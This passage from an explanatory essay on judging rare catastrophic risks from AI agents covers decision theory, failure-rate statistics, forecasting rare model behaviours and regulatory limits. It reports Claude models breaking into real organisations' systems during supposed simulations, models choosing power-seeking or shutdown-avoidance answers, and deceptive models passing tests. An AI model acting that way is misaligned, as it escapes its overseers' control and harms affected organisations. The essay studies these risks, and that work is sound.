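0.9999 × ln(1 + 1/W) + 0.0001 × ln(1 − 5,000/W).

This is positive only if W is above about 6,300. A poorer firm that wants the fastest growth over time should refuse the agent, even though each task would raise its expected wealth.

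Economists have objected to the larger claims of this school. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) argues that an influential paper by Peters never defines the economic problem it addresses, and interprets the paper's advice as maximising an investment's growth rate. For bets that multiply wealth, this is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth, as the school accepts in its own work. Maximising growth therefore reflects one attitude to risk among many, and a player who stakes less than a quarter because losses hurt them more than logarithmic utility implies is not making a mistake. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) agrees that Peters goes too far in calling expected utility theory a mathematical error, but describes growth over time as a sensible alternative.

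The distinction between the two averages is sound, and anyone who judges an agent by its expected value should check who will receive that value. But maximising growth is an incomplete answer to ruin, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the rule therefore forbids any chance of losing everything, however small the chance or large the benefit.

### Precaution

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a similar prohibition for society as a whole:

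1. Small risks of ruin that people take again and again add up to certain ruin.
2. The cost of ruin may be infinite, in which case no finite benefit can make up for it.
3. People should therefore not weigh such risks against benefits. If they suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, they should not take it until they are nearly certain that it is safe.

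The people who propose the action must supply the evidence. Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to specific kinds of risk so that it does not lead to "paranoia and paralysis".

Repeated risks make ruin certain only if they do not shrink fast enough. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin on each of its first 10,000 tasks, and its makers halve this chance after every 10,000 tasks. Over an endless run, the chances add up to 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02, so the agent has about a 98% chance of never causing ruin.

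A more serious difficulty is that inaction can also lead to ruin. Suppose a society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed by a pandemic each year. An agent could develop vaccines that halve this danger, but using the agent carries a one-time 1 in 1,000 risk of an equally bad disaster. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 1% without the agent and 0.6% with it. A strict ban on risking ruin would rule out the agent, even though it would remove a larger risk than it adds. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, comparing expected losses doesn't help either. People could instead choose whichever option has the lower total chance of ruin, but without a limit on what they will pay, they would again have to spend $10 trillion on Nordhaus's asteroid.

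Defenders of precaution can reply that one risk is better known than the other. Humanity has survived natural pandemics for a very long time, which limits how high that risk can be, whereas the figure of 1 in 1,000 for a new agent may be little more than a guess. This is a good reason to demand better evidence before using something new whose harm could spread everywhere, and to begin with uses whose harm can't spread, but a weaker reason to refuse to compare the risks at all. In the rule, "suspected" must also mean more than "conceivable", since someone can imagine a chain of events leading from any email to a disaster.

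### Fanaticism

People who take improbable disasters seriously because they would be so bad need to know how far to take this reasoning. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life. The other does speculative physics research that has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. The second donation has the higher expected value. Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's sense, is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough gain is better than a guaranteed modest gain. The corresponding view about losses is that people should accept a guaranteed harm to avoid any chance, however small, of a sufficiently terrible one.

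In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard this is to avoid. Someone about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. The person dies that night, after 50,000 trades have reduced the chance of getting any extra life to less than one in 10²¹.

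Every theory of how to value such tickets must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It may be reckless, and favour giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one.
- It may be timid, and allow people to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a prize because of a tiny fall in its probability.
- It may be non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C although A is not better than C.

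The same problem arises for losses. A 99.9% chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than one certain year. Repeating this step, with a slightly lower probability and much longer suffering each time, leads to the conclusion that an almost negligible chance of suffering for an immense time is worse than one certain year. The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible for suffering, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem to become less bad as the years add up. A limit also makes choices depend on distant events they can't affect, so how much the next disaster matters could depend on how much suffering there was in ancient Egypt.

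### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) offers a more direct solution, treating very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes. Someone who maximises expected utility may keep paying for long shots and, with high probability, end up poor and close to death. As Wilkinson explains the argument, people live only once and make too few decisions for such gambles to pay off.

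Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many decisions by many people, so gambles that fail for nearly everyone who takes them may still turn out well overall. Intuitions about small probabilities are also unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

It is also hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the next day, which was about that high. This is also the failure rate in the running example. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each task would value the agent at about +1 per task instead of +0.5, and would ignore about 100 catastrophes in a million tasks. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological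 decision theory* that such rules also disregard how bad the ignored outcome is, so a loss of 5 billion would count no more than a loss of 5,000.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version that ignores the best and worst ends of the whole distribution of results, except to break ties. This discards the cases that CVaR measures. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

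These objections are strongest against a fixed threshold for single actions. For an agent that will do a million tasks, the relevant probability is that of at least one catastrophe across all of them. In the running example that probability is practically 1, so taking the risk seriously doesn't require fanaticism about very small probabilities.

### Butterfly-effect catastrophes

Suppose someone wonders whether sending an email might eventually lead to nuclear war. On Monton's view, the chance is too small to matter. On Wilkinson's view, it matters, but so does the chance that not sending the email leads to war, and if the symmetry argument holds, the two chances are equal. Sending the email is therefore permissible on both views. The symmetry argument works here even if the expected harm is infinite, because two actions with the same probability of every outcome are equally good.

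The two views lead to different conclusions if the symmetry is slightly broken. Suppose that sending the email raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10¹⁵, and that extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, far more than an ordinary email is worth. No experiment could detect such a small difference, so someone who counts every probability needs a reason to think that the chances are almost exactly equal. Greaves's matching stories and the mixing of chaotic systems give such a reason for the timing of an email, but not for everything an agent does. Monton's followers can ignore the difference without settling whether the chances are that close.

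Thresholds for ignoring small risks have the opposite problem when an agent exists in many copies. If a million copies each independently add a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, each copy's risk may fall below the threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A threshold is reasonable only if people apply it to the combined risk from everything the copies do. Even then, ignoring effects that nobody has any reason to expect is safer than ignoring a known but improbable way the agent could fail.

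### Learning without fatal mistakes

Most learning agents find out which actions are bad by trying them, which doesn't work if one bad action ends everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. On each round t, let μₜ be the probability that the agent's action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through T rounds is

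μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent tries to keep this product close to the mentor's while asking as few questions as possible. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Without further assumptions, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it asks constantly. Suppose that every task offers two buttons, one of which is fatal, and that earlier tasks give no clue which. An agent that guesses ten times has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving.

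Plaut and colleagues prove a much better result if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where mistakes are recoverable. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help. For example, if the number of requests grew as the square root of the number of rounds, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 rounds but only 1,000 times in a million.

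*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method. The agent acts on what it has learned if the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. The same approach can limit total irreversible damage when no single event is fatal.

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor's own actions are. If they carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin per task, an agent that matches the mentor has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 tasks. The agent must also ask the mentor, which Summer Yue's email agent failed to do, and the mentor must answer before the agent has to act.

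Chaos adds another difficulty, because states that look alike may lead to very different results. In the baker's map, for example, fatal starting points could alternate with safe ones in some 2,000 narrow stripes. An agent would then need examples from almost every stripe before it could rely on similar cases, and a mentor who couldn't measure the starting point precisely enough wouldn't know whether it was safe either. Asking for help can prevent irreversible mistakes that somebody knows how to recognise, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but not a catastrophe that neither the agent nor the mentor can foresee.

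## Estimating rare failures and setting limits on them

An agent can ask for help only with dangers that somebody can recognise. For other dangers, people have to estimate how often the agent will fail and decide whether that rate is low enough. Ordinary testing can show that failures are uncommon, but showing that they are extremely rare takes far too long. Newer methods extrapolate from near misses or analyse a model's internal workings, but some of them fail in chaotic environments.

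### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails independently on each trial with probability p. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n clean trials, people can therefore take

p ≤ 3/n

as a 95% upper bound. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

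| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Mean result per task at that rate | Chance that the agent in the running example passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | −14 | 90% |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | +0.5 | 5% |

A thousand clean trials are thus compatible with an agent that loses 14 units per task on average. It takes about 15,000 clean trials to rule out a negative mean and about 30,000 to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 will nearly always fail at least once in those 30,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of completing them without a failure, an agent would need a rate of about 1 in 585,000. Testers can allow one failure if they run more trials. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so about 47,000 trials would support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

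The rule assumes that the trials resemble the agent's real tasks and that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

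Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but it is a poor measure of the danger because all four happened in tests from one outside partner, where a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet. Millions of transcripts from other settings add little evidence about what a model does in those tests.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that such software fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

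Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version for 300,000 hours is feasible. But engineers must also test whether the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli showed that this takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did.

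Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a different direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that people start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, so that every rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for a million more. A stronger conclusion requires other evidence, for example about how the makers designed and checked the program.

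Both results assume that the program and its use stay the same. Strictly speaking, a revised program is a new program, and its failure-free record starts again at zero unless someone can show that the revision is harmless. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because developers replace the underlying models every few months and an open-ended agent also changes its own tools and methods. The environment may also change, for example by moving into a different climate in Lorenz's sense.

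METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its confidence in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents. The model performed an enormous number of tasks in those weeks, so the record is good evidence that visible disasters are rare per task. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the record alone would support only a 50% chance of avoiding a major incident for the same number of weeks again at the same level of use.

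### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close each successful trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model generates its words partly at random, so even a request it nearly always refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for a failure.

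Their method has three steps:

1. They calculate the elicitation probability p for each of several hundred test requests and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extreme value theory, which Pérez Mendoza and Godin also used, implies that such a line fits many kinds of tail.
3. They extend the line to estimate the highest score among a much larger number of requests.

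Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. The testers would have predicted a serious weakness from a thousand requests, even though probably none of them caused a failure.

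Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When the bad choice had not yet been more likely than not in any test, the forecasts had an average error of 0.14, which is large for a probability, but they were still useful as a warning.

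These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They also assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, which won't hold if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. Very small probabilities on many requests can also add up to a likely failure, so the worst request isn't the only concern.

### Training a model so that forecasts work

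The forecast can fail badly even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, so the line fitted to the test scores would describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred.

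Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real prompts marked as toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Some of the error in any forecast is noise, but the rest depends on the shape of the model's tail, which training can change. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to be easier to forecast. At each step, the training program randomly splits a set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

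A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that lower risk scores.

In the main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly to keep the password. Both approaches made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid with traps that appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The squared forecast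 error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for reward.

The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and the main tasks were artificial. The method also requires a deployment-sized set of scores for the training tasks, so it saves effort mainly when developers must make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. To check for one version of this problem, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

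### Estimating failure rates from a model's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without having to observe one. Its researchers study the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Their guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen, because a deceptive model might behave well in every test.

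One of ARC's examples concerns whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 sampled numbers have an average score of 0.02, ordinary sampling estimates that all the numbers average 0.02. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats the checked scores as no evidence about the others, so its estimate is 1,000 × 0.02/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If the reason for expecting zero is wrong, this estimate may be very bad, but ARC hopes a better argument can then correct it.

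ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. But this result holds on average over networks with random weights, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack. ARC plans to track how that structure forms during training and use it to improve the estimates, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

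Wu and Hilton (2025) tested more immediate methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They allowed about 65,000 samples to estimate the frequency of outputs that small models produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The most accurate method was importance sampling, which seeks out inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects for how uncommon those inputs are. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling requires testers to cause many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

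### When the trigger is chaotic

Suppose the catastrophes in the running example depend on details of the environment that nobody can measure. Counting them still works if the environment's statistics are stable, because testers don't need to know which tasks will fail. The trials must still be realistic, and people must be able to trace any harm to the agent.

Extrapolating from near misses probably would not work. Jones and colleagues can calculate elicitation probabilities because the randomness is inside the language model. If the randomness is in the environment, testers have to repeat each task thousands of times to estimate the chance of disaster. If every task carries the same risk of 1 in 10,000, the riskiest task is no riskier than the average one, so there is no tail to extrapolate. Using exact starting states instead of tasks would not help, because each state either leads to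 catastrophe or doesn't, and a fatal state can lie between two safe ones, as in the baker's map. Schwarzer and Niekum's training relies on the same kind of score and would have the same weakness. Their grid was not chaotic, and its traps were visible.

ARC's approach might still partly work. A model's weights determine how it responds to each situation, but not how often that situation occurs. ARC accepts that people must learn these frequencies from samples, since nothing has optimised nature to deceive them. An estimator would then need only the environment's long-run statistics, not its exact state. Nobody has built such an estimator for an agent that acts in a chaotic world.

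Multilevel splitting is more promising for a chaotic system that people can simulate. Suppose a catastrophe develops through four stages, and one case in ten passes each stage. Testers run 1,000 simulations, keep the 100 or so that pass the first stage, make ten slightly altered copies of each, and repeat the process for the remaining stages. Chaos helps because it makes the copies diverge quickly. After about 4,000 partial runs, the testers have about 100 catastrophes to study. Ordinary simulation would take about a million full runs to produce that many. Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2018) used a related method in *Computation of Extreme Heat Waves in Climate Models Using a Large Deviation Algorithm* to generate a far larger number of extreme heat waves than ordinary runs would have produced. Multilevel splitting is little help with a catastrophe that develops without warning signs.

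### Limits on catastrophe in other industries

European and US regulators allow large aircraft at most about one catastrophe in a billion flight hours from any single "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, serious accidents had historically happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours in new designs. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a limit of one in a billion for each.

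The European rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. For software, regulators require stricter development and checking when an error would have worse consequences. They don't require makers to measure the software's failure rate, because nobody can test it for billions of hours.

A limit of one failure in a billion would allow much more frequent failures in AI than in aviation. Airliners fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so a fault that causes one disaster per billion flight hours would cause one about every decade. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of requests a day. A system that handles 2 billion requests a day and fails once per billion would fail twice a day. The tolerable failure rate per task therefore depends on how many tasks all copies of the system do in total.

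Nuclear regulators set limits per reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radiation in 100,000. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one in 4,000. Many of those reactors had older designs or different regulators, so this rate doesn't refute the calculations for any one plant. But three of the five cores melted after a single tsunami, which shows how a shared cause can make estimates that treat reactors separately unreliable.

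In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if operators have reduced it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

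### One large accident or many small ones

A limit on each person's risk is the same whether 1,000 people would die in one disaster or in 1,000 separate accidents. The British bands are limits of this kind, as are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's health goals, which compare a nearby resident's risk from the reactor with that resident's other risks. The aviation rules depend partly on severity. A failure that might kill a small number of occupants is allowed once in 10 million flight hours, 100 times as often as one that would destroy the aircraft. The allowed rate therefore falls faster than the death toll rises if the larger accident kills fewer than 100 times as many people. But the limit on failures that would destroy the aircraft is the same for an airliner with 100 seats as for one with 500.

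Some regulators also limit the frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people:

F(N) ≤ k/N^α.

This is close to Yao's formula for AI. In both, one large accident counts as worse than many small ones only if α is above 1. For sites that handle dangerous substances, Hong Kong has used an α of 1 and the Netherlands an α of 2.

| Deaths in one accident | Hong Kong, α = 1 | Netherlands, α = 2 |
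|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a million years | once in a billion years |

Hong Kong adds a sharp cut-off at 1,000 deaths, beyond which an accident must be rarer than once in a billion years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a single limit instead of a line, and regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch line is 500 times as strict for 50 deaths, but it is a planning guideline, while the British figure is the limit of what is tolerable at all.

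Evans and Verlander (1997) criticise such lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* A site that slightly crosses the line at one size of accident fails, even if it is far below the line everywhere else, while a site that just touches the line at every size passes, although it may be more dangerous overall. The result also depends on what counts as one site. A thousand sites that each kill ten people once in 10,000 years would all meet Hong Kong's limit, yet together they would have such an accident every ten years on average. Similarly, each copy of an AI company's agent could meet a limit that the copies together exceed.

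### What AI developers and regulators accept

As of late 2026, no leading AI developer or regulator seems to have stated a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but sets no maximum frequency. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define and justify their own criteria for accepting risks. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set explicit limits on risk but use them mainly to decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

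Capabilities can be hard to judge too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions in words. It calls undetected severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that affect a model's behaviour generally) "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.4% with "very unlikely" taken as 1%, and 2% with it taken as 5%. A regulator would need someone to assign numbers to these phrases before comparing them with a limit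 like aviation's. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the evidence for that rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they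 could not check the underlying data.

METR's most important criticism is that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A thousand clean trials have the same weakness in the running example, because the faulty agent would get through all of them without a failure 90% of the time. METR's agreement also depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it gives little assurance about more capable models that undergo the same tests.
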